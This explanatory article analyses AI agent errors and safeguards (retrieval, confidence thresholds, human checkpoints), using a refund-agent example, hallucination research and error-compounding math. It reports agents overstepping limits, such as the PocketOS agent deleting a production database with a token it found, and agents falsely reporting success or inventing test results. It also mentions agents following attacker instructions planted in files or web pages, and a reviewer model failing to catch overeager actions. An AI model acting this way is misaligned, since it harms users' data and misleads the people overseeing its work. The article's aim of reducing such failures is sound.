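# Errors in AI agents, and reducing them with retrieval, confidence thresholds and human checkpoints

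## What an AI agent is, and the three safeguards in outline

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools are outside software, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. Agents fix bugs in large code repositories, operate web browsers and deal with customers, and they make mistakes. In a typical failure, the model produces or relies on an unsupported claim, and the agent acts on it before anyone has checked it.

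Developers have three main safeguards against this. Retrieval fetches relevant documents so that the model can answer from them instead of from what it learned in training. A confidence threshold keeps the agent from acting alone when it is too likely to be wrong. A human checkpoint pauses the work until a person approves the next step. How much each one helps depends on how an agent works and why language models make things up.

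### The agent loop

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. Ordinary software, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing the shop's instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's message. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "find the orders for this email address". The model only produces text, so it cannot run the query itself. The harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now use the order details to propose its next call. This repeats until the model writes a message to the customer instead of requesting another tool. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls it the heart of every AI agent.

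A run is the full sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results on one task. Runs can get long; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Every result stays in the prompt, so the harness must eventually shorten the history to fit the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Codex does this by replacing the history with a smaller list of items that represents it.

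Errors persist easily in such a loop. The model's output at step two is part of its input at step five, so a wrong assumption stays in the history, where it looks much like a finding. The loop can also end before the job is done, because it stops when the model emits a closing message. In Bolin's example, the message reports that the agent has added a file the user asked for, which ends the turn but doesn't prove that the file is correct.

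Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) write the same cycle in mathematical form in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. At step *t* the world is in state S_t, and the agent receives an observation O_t that covers only part of it. The agent updates its memory M_t, produces reasoning Z_t, and draws an action A_t from a distribution that depends on Z_t and M_t. The action moves the world to a new state S_{t+1}, and feedback from it enters the next round. The action does not depend directly on the true state S_t, so if the memory holds a wrong delivery date, the agent will act sensibly for that date instead of the real one.

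### Why language models produce unsupported statements

A hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact but that neither the sources it was given nor the world supports. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

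Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a pretrained model will produce false statements of a certain type. The type is the arbitrary fact, one that no rule or pattern lets you work out, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. In simplified form the bound is:

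hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − miscalibration − small terms

Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated when the probability it gives to a group of statements matches how often such statements appear in the kind of text it learned from.

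The bound rests on the Good–Turing estimate, a long-established way to estimate the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new. The estimate is the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far. If half the lunch reports in the training text appear once, then about half of future lunch reports will be ones the model has never seen, and a calibrated model must put about half its probability on unseen reports. But the training text doesn't show which unseen reports are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false reports. Such a model would make up about half of the lunch reports it generates. The small terms in the bound cover sampling error and the ratio of true statements to false ones. In one version of the bound, which holds with 99% probability, the sampling term is 7/√n for n training documents, or 0.7 percentage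 points for a million documents.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relation. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration. They also found a positive relation in larger models that they fine-tuned on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about those examples, cut hallucination by up to 40%. The coefficients varied considerably between kinds of model, so the bound is better for understanding the mechanism than for predicting a given product's error rate.

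Kalai and Vempala say that this theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, and training after pretraining tends to reduce both calibration and hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in training, or on facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Models have often invented book and article references, but most real references appear in many places, so these errors need another explanation, possibly limited model capacity. The theorem also assumes an idealised setting in which the training text contains no errors, each document holds at most one fact and nobody prompts the model. Kalai and Vempala allow that real-world complications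 could lower the minimum hallucination rate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the same framework, giving up calibration mostly fails to prevent hallucination. A model that produces statements outside its training data very probably hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, and a larger training set alone does not solve the problem. However, they define facts narrowly, as only those statements that the source of the training text could have produced, so a true sentence absent from that source counts as a hallucination.

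The delivery date of a customer's order appears nowhere in the training data, so the refund agent has to look it up. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make false statements about a document it has been given. Someone can compare the output with the document and filter out the mistakes. Grounding means tying a statement or an action to evidence that can be checked, such as a document or the current state of a system.

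### Why guessing survives further training

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives this training because of how benchmarks are scored. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use this scoring, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software fixes pass a set of checks.

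OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how many errors this kind of marking can hide. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

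Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points by answering, the same as by abstaining, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

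This argument is about the best strategy for taking a test. It does not establish how much of any real model's hallucination comes from benchmarks, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Training experiments provide some of the missing evidence. In a pilot study reported in *KARL* (2026), models trained on factual questions received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their accuracy improved, but they stopped abstaining entirely and had high hallucination rates. A fixed reward for abstaining often led models to decline every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The evidence that rewarding only correct answers encourages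 guessing therefore looks solid, but the size of the effect in commercial models remains unclear.

Looking things up does not remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues note, all-or-nothing marking still favours a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. An agent that searches for the shop's refund policy and finds nothing may well assume a 30-day limit because many shops have one.

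### When output becomes action

The scoring argument treats all wrong answers alike, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It omits how greatly an agent's errors can differ in their consequences. A customer can ignore a false sentence about the refund policy or ask again, but a wrong payment has already been made. Arunkumar and colleagues note more generally that once a model can change files, run code or operate a computer, its hallucinations can become concrete failures.

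It also becomes harder to notice that something is wrong. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. A refund agent's main output is the money it moves. The agent can send a polite, well-written message while refunding the wrong person, and a manager who reads only the messages will miss the error.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents' mistakes are a problem mainly because they happen early, confidently and irreversibly, before a system-level check can catch them. Judging the final answer is therefore too late. The agent's uncertainty has to be estimated during the run to guide its next step, while it can still ask a question, make a new plan, stop or hand over the task.

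A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a step, an answer or a whole run is to be right. Reliable scores are hard to produce. The threshold is the score below which the agent must not act alone. It can instead escalate, which means passing the decision to a person or a stronger model. A checkpoint pauses the run until a person or an automated reviewer approves what comes next. A shop can put a checkpoint before every refund, whatever the score, or only before refunds that score below the threshold.

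### The refund agent in numbers

The shop's agent takes six steps on each case:

1. Read the customer's message.
2. Find the order.
3. Retrieve the refund policy.
4. Compute the amount.
5. Issue the refund.
6. Write to the customer.

The agent handles 1,000 cases a day, and each step is right 98% of the time. A human review of a case costs $4, and a wrong refund costs the shop $80. These figures are invented for illustration. In a real shop, some steps would be more reliable than others, since finding an order by its number is easier than applying a policy to an odd complaint.

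Having a person review every case would cost $4,000 a day. Reviewing none would save that money but let every mistake through, and a single wrong refund costs as much as twenty reviews. Steps one to four only read and calculate, so the shop can still correct a mistake there at little cost before step five moves money.

Retrieval comes before the model proposes an action. At step three of the loop, the harness adds the policy text to the history, and the model uses it to work out the refund. The confidence threshold applies after the model requests the refund but before the harness pays it, and the confidence score determines whether the request goes straight through. The human checkpoint belongs at the same stage, so that a reviewer can look at the order, the policy and the amount before the money is paid.

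## Listing the ways the agent can go wrong

Retrieval, thresholds and checkpoints each stop only some mistakes. To choose between them, the shop needs a list of what its refund agent can get wrong. The list is much more useful if every entry separates the cause, the event and the harm.

### Cause, event and harm

Suppose the agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way, but the payment never went through. The false message is the event. The cause could be the model, if it overlooked the payment result when writing its closing message. It could also be ordinary software, if the payment tool timed out and the harness dropped the error. A better model might read payment results more carefully, but it can't react to an error it never receives. The harm is that the customer goes without her money, though there may be almost no harm if someone at the shop notices the same afternoon.

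In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation for bugs in agent software. They recorded each bug's fault, the symptom developers saw and the root cause, and measured how well symptoms predicted causes. When an installation failed, the cause was a change in an outside library 93% of the time. When an agent behaved oddly, for instance by repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role, the most common cause was poor handling of state, the software's record of a run's progress. But this explained only half the cases, so developers can't reliably tell from odd behaviour what needs repair.

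The cause of a failure is harder to find in a long run, because the first thing that looks wrong may be harmless. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, look for the error whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. It may not be the earliest error, since capable agents often correct their own mistakes. If the refund agent misspells a name at step two and corrects it in the next call, the misspelling didn't cause the wrong refund at step five.

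The harm from an error depends on many things besides the agent. A wrong refund costs the shop $80 if it is paid immediately, but perhaps nothing if the harness holds payments for an hour and someone cancels in time. An agent can also do harm through what it says. In 2025 Fortune reported that the customer support AI for Cursor, a coding tool from the startup Anysphere, had set off a wave of cancellations.

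The shop can draft the list by going through the agent's six steps and writing down what could go wrong at each. It should then correct the draft against real runs. If each step is 98% reliable, about 20 of the day's 1,000 cases go wrong at any given step, so a random sample of 200 cases would contain only about four of them. Complaints and reversed refunds turn up examples faster, but they miss every error that nobody noticed.

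Two people should label the same runs separately and compare their labels. Shah and colleagues had two annotators decide which software projects counted as agent software. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.32 at first. It rose to 0.83 after they settled their disagreements and tightened the criteria. Deciding why an agent made an error, such as paying the wrong person, is probably harder than deciding whether a project is agent software.

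### Eight types of failure

Published taxonomies divide failures quite finely. Bi and colleagues list ten modes, Shah and colleagues list 34 fault types, and Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list 18 categories in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. Eight categories are enough for the refund agent.

The agent may invent a tool or an argument. An invented tool usually does little damage, because the harness can't run it and returns an error. An invented argument is more dangerous. For example, a customer may write "please refund my headphones" without giving the order number that the refund tool requires, and the model may fill in a plausible number that belongs to somebody else. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a test called NoisyToolBench in which models tended to make up missing required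 values instead of asking for them.

The agent may also pick the wrong tool. For example, the parcel has arrived damaged and the customer wants her money back, but the agent calls the tool that cancels undelivered orders. Yu and colleagues found many errors of this sort when they tested a model called MiroThinker-30B on hard questions that it had to answer by searching the web. In about 13% of the 19,574 steps it took over four benchmarks, the model used a tool for something the tool wasn't meant to do, typically by typing a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page. It got a tool's name wrong in about 3% of steps. Badly formatted calls were much rarer, with only 0.2% of steps containing one that the software couldn't read.

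An agent can call the right tool with the right arguments and still misread the result. For example, a database returns the order total along with the price of each item, and the agent refunds the total although the customer sent back only one item. In a related failure, which Yu and colleagues call observation neglect, the agent doesn't use evidence that is already in the results. On XBench-DS, a search benchmark, they found this in 18 of 100 runs by MiroThinker and 2 of 100 by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

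Stale or missing information leads to errors even when the model reads everything correctly. For example, if the shop shortens its return period but the policy database still holds the old text, the agent can approve late returns. Information can also disappear during a run when the harness shortens a long history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their file access. In 28 of them, a user's instruction had dropped out of the agent's context in this way.

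The unpaid refund described earlier is a false report of success. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps, in 11%. Zhong and colleagues call these false accounts lying, which is debatable, but they still leave the user with false information.

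An endless loop is easier to spot. The agent searches for an order under the customer's email address, finds nothing, and repeats the same search until the harness cuts it off. This wastes time and computing power, and a loop around the payment step could pay the same refund several times. Stopping too early is the opposite error, and for some models it is far more common. On XBench-DS, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 75 of 100 runs, while MiroThinker did so once.

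Sometimes the agent does more than anyone asked. For example, a customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent sees that it is two weeks late and refunds the whole order. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

Finally, the agent can act on the wrong target because it misjudges the scope of an action. For example, it might try to refund one order by reversing a card payment that covered three. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems that symbol also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent hadn't marked it as a literal name, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

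### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

The refund for the late parcel and the refund for three orders both look like wrongly paid money in the accounts, but they need different safeguards. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its coding agent, distinguishes overeager behavior from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misunderstands what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared database for a private test copy.

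Better information can prevent the honest mistake. If the harness shows which orders a payment covers before reversing it, the agent has a good chance of noticing the other two. More information wouldn't have helped with the late parcel, because the agent was right that it was late but didn't have permission to refund it. The shop could have the harness block any refund the customer hasn't requested, or make the agent get a person's approval.

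Many real cases fall between the two because people give vague instructions. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a group of them, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. In another, the user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

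Anthropic says the defence in either case is to block the action, but deciding whether to block it requires different evidence in each. Anthropic uses a second model to review risky actions. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, because those could contain misleading text. Without the results, if the user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. The arrangement therefore works much better for checking whether an action is permitted than for checking whether it has the right target.

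Permission is hard to judge. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The percentage is rough because there were only 52 cases, but the pattern is plausible and would carry over to refunds. A customer who writes "Please sort this out" is asking for help, but it's not obvious how much money that request authorises.

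### Three incidents from 2026

A single action can be both overeager and mistaken. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, the live database its customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

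The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent's single request deleted the volume within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

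Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, but differs from Crane's post on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect has full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Crane also believed the recent backups were lost. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies elsewhere.

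The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the data had been restored, within 30 minutes of the two making contact. (The article mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's product.) Accounts in which three months of bookings were permanently lost are therefore out of date.

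It is much less certain why the agent did it. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had broken a rule against unrequested destructive actions. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. That seems right, because a model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text to fit the history it is given, and this explanation may not match what produced the action.

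If the explanation is roughly correct, the agent made both kinds of error. It had no permission to delete anything, and it was wrong about what the volume contained. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion whether or not the agent was right about the volume. A check on the volume might also have prevented it, provided the agent acted on the result. Railway's software made the harm worse. A volume deleted through the company's website could be restored for 48 hours, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay there.

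Similar reports followed with a newer model. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) described in July how Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. It looks like the agent simply acted on the wrong target, although Antipov also draws a lesson about the dangers of unlimited access rights.

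In August the same model deleted a developer's home directory during a routine backup. It mistook the directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error, Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Abdelwahab had described this tendency after the PocketOS case, saying that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent often keeps going and can make things worse. Neither the July nor the August story has an account like Railway's, so outsiders have less to check the details against.

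### What studies of real failures have counted

Incidents like these make the news because they are dramatic, and they don't show which failures are common. Systematic counts are a better guide, but each covers only part of the problem.

Shah and colleagues counted bugs in the software around the model. They chose 40 popular open-source Python projects, gathered 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted fixes, and drew a random sample of 385 that preserved the mix of project types. Two of them read the sample in batches of 25 and revised their categories as they went. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned infrastructure such as installation, outside libraries and error handling. Reasoning and control accounted for 86, context and memory for 67, and tools and outside services for 62. These figures add up to 370, not 385. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and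 changes in outside libraries (22%).

Poor judgement by the model may be a bigger problem than the sample suggests. The sample consists of problems that programmers reported and then closed or fixed, and a model that misjudges a customer's complaint rarely produces such a report. The researchers also surveyed 145 developers, and 84% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, though some asked for it to include semantic failures, in which the software runs but the meaning is wrong. For the refund shop, the main lesson is to inspect the harness before blaming the model.

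Yu and colleagues studied the model's errors. Besides the web searches, they examined two deep research agents, which gather many sources and write a long report, on 100 tasks each. The agent running on GPT-5 drifted from the user's instructions in 51 reports and made claims that its sources didn't support in 25. The other, running on a model called Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 and made unsupported claims in 80. The two agents did the same job but had almost opposite weaknesses, which is a good reason not to reuse another agent's list of failures unchanged.

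Their search results also show that errors and outcomes can be only loosely connected. On the GAIA benchmark, only 28% of MiroThinker's steps were free of tool and search errors, yet the agent recovered from many of these errors and got 63% of the answers right. On BrowseComp, a harder test, 75% of its steps were free of such errors, but it got only 17% of the answers right.

GPT-5 assigned all of these labels, including those for the agent that itself ran on GPT-5. When Bi and colleagues asked language models to diagnose failed runs directly, the best model, GPT-5.1, reached only 18% accuracy. That is some reason for caution, although the judge in the study by Yu and colleagues was probably more accurate, because recognising an unsupported claim in a report is easier than pinpointing why a run failed. Still, the large differences deserve more trust than the exact counts, and stronger models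 have appeared since.

The best evidence on harm is the file study by Zhong and colleagues. It covers 290 reports about 13 coding agents, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from the issue pages of GitHub projects, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm.

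Among the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent. The model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, most often through an action that didn't match what the user wanted. It pursued the wrong goal in 76, went beyond the scope of the task in 50 and misused a tool in 27, with some overlap. Failures in the harness played a part in more reports, 218.

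These figures can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs ended well. They probably also understate silent failures, because people who never notice the harm don't report it. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where the timing was known.

Some of the reports involve outsiders, including 21 in which the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page. By contrast, Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) is mostly about attacks. It includes failures that arise without an attacker, but it adds little to a list of the agent's own errors.

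Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports, and this is the most useful result for the shop. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking permission, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

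In 31 reports, the approval request showed the agent's proposed command but left the user to work out its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A refund request that shows only an order number and an amount has the same defect. The reviewer can't see that the payment covers three orders, or that the customer only asked where her parcel was.

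## Estimating how errors build up over a chain of tool calls

To estimate how many of the day's 1,000 refund cases will go wrong, the shop has to work out the reliability of a whole run from the reliability of its single steps. The usual method is to multiply the step reliabilities together, but the result is easy to misread.

### Multiplying the steps

If each step is right with probability *p* and no step affects another, the chance that all *N* steps are right is *p*^*N*. For the refund agent's six steps at 98%, that is 0.98^6, or about 0.886, so about 114 cases in 1,000 have at least one error. If all of them ended in a wrong refund, the shop would lose about $9,100 a day, more than twice the $4,000 it would pay to have a person review everything. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because in about 18 of the 114 cases the only error comes at step six, after the agent has paid the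 right amount.

Longer runs do much worse. With *p* = 0.99, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For *s* = 0.5 this gives 35 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks small on a one-step test can therefore multiply the length of the tasks an agent can finish. Even short chains need very accurate steps to be reliable. For the refund agent to handle 99% of cases without an error, each step would have to be right about 99.83% of the time.

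Sinha and colleagues state the assumptions behind p^N: accuracy stays the same throughout the run, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. Real agents violate all three. MiroThinker answered most of the GAIA questions correctly even though only 28% of its steps were free of error. At that rate, p^N falls below 1% after four steps. The formula estimates the chance of an error-free run, which can differ greatly from the chance of a successful one.

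### When one step depends on another

An exact version of the formula drops the assumption of independence. Lin and colleagues write the chance that every step is right as

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

where λ_t is the chance that step *t* goes wrong given that all the earlier steps were right. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. To use it, the shop would label the steps of past runs and, at each step, count only the runs that were still clean when they reached it. With 1,000 labelled cases, about 904 would still be clean at the start of step six. In a 60-step run with the same error rate, only about 304 would be clean at the start of the last step, so estimates for late steps are much less certain.

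It's tempting to multiply each step's average accuracy over all runs instead, including runs that had already gone wrong. For two steps with average accuracies p₁ and p₂, the correct result is

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between success at the first step and success at the second. Suppose both averages are 98%. With ρ = 0, about 40 runs in 1,000 contain an error. With ρ = 0.5 it's about 30, and with ρ = 1 it's 20, because the errors then fall in the same runs and leave more of the others untouched. The same reasoning limits the refund agent's result. If errors at its six steps never fell in the same case, 120 cases a day would go wrong, and if they always did, only 20 would. The estimate of 114 is close to the worst that these averages allow.

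Dependence between errors seems to help here only because the average accuracy of each step is held fixed. If 98% is instead the accuracy of a step when no earlier step has gone wrong, an error that causes three more leaves the estimate at 114, but it makes the runs that already contain an error worse and perhaps harder to recover.

Lin and colleagues measured dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent acts and reads the result. Steps tended to succeed or fail together for both models tested, and beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance that all of them would succeed. In chains of questions without a real environment, they found a small correlation in only one of four conditions. Dependence between steps is also one reason why multiplying an agent's confidence scores for single steps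 doesn't give a reliable score for the whole run.

Assuming independence can produce a very large error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. From six answers to each question, the paper estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant in a group four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 right only 85.8% of the time on average. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

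The drop is serious, but independent errors would have produced a far steeper one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. With independent errors, its result would have been about 70% (0.978^16), but the measured result was 92.4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the same formula gives 23%, while the measured result was 63%.

This is because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries, barely below its single-try score. Failures on different variants of a question were nearly independent. In most groups of four variants where one of the top 12 models failed, it failed on only one variant and solved the other three every time. So the shop can miss problems by rerunning an old refund request that it would find by slightly rewording the request. Reruns matter more with weak models.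 GPT-6 Luna scored 74.8% on a single try but 60.9% when it had to be right on all four.

These percentages don't apply to refunds. While building the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models also had no tools and answered in a single turn. But the gap between being right once and being right every time is likely to appear in other work, and an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day needs to be right every time.

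### Allowing for recovery

The exact formula still counts a run as lost after its first error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in which a run can recover. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, while a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r*, fails irreversibly with probability *b*, or stays contaminated.

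Their illustrative rates are *q* = 3% and *b* = 5%. Over 60 steps, a run that starts clean ends as follows:

| Recovery rate per step (*r*) | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| 25% | 70% | 7% | 23% |

While clean, the agent makes errors at the same rate in all three rows, so the results differ because of what happens after an error. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails is b/(r + b). If the run is long enough, half of all errors end in failure at a 5% recovery rate, compared with one in six at 25%.

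Wang and colleagues' conclusion that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate seems a little strong. If recovery stays at 5% and the error rate halves to 1.5%, 61% of runs end clean and 30% fail, which is not much worse than the result of a fivefold increase in recovery. Which change is easier to make will depend on the agent.

A constant failure rate also doesn't suit the refund agent, because its errors become costly all at once, when it pays at step five. At 2% errors per step and no recovery, about 78 cases in 1,000 reach step five with an error. If the agent had a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each later step, the number would fall only to 53. An agent has many chances to notice a mistake in a 60-step run, but the refund agent has at most three before it pays.

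A developer can replace invented rates with measured ones by fitting such a model to an agent's own logs, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes. The paper's model has two end states, success and failure, and several working states in between. It isn't meant to recover every hidden state, and a contaminated run can look exactly like a clean one, so someone still has to read a sample of runs and label the mistakes.

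### What happens after a first mistake

TRAVERSE is the largest labelled collection of this kind. Rahman, Kim and colleagues analysed 2,518 agent runs for it in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Agents operated a computer through a terminal in 1,851 of the runs, fixed software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. They ran on models from several companies, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Runs averaged about 30 steps in the two larger groups, and some reached 200.

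A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led the task away from a solution. The second condition matters because, in hindsight, every step before a bad outcome starts to look wrong. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. A third annotator settled disagreements. The researchers took the labels for all the other steps in the software and computer runs from existing datasets, which they checked and standardised.

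In software work, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If errors were independent, the two rates in each pair would be about the same.

When a run contained an identifiable first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of cases. Language models that read the agents' reasoning judged that the agent never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of these runs. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually after an error message. When there was no visible failure, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven.

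Most failures were also silent, in that the last step in 84.1% of failed software and computer runs was labelled correct by the annotators. Even after a wrong step, the next software step was right about 60% of the time. An agent can soon return to making locally sensible decisions and still fail because they rely on a wrong order number or a deleted file. So the 60% figure can't be used as the recovery rate in the three-state model.

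Recovery depended heavily on the environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed errors they had missed. Computer-use agents noticed more often that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. A refund agent is probably more like a computer-use agent, because the payment tool can confirm that $60 went out but can't check whether the customer was owed it.

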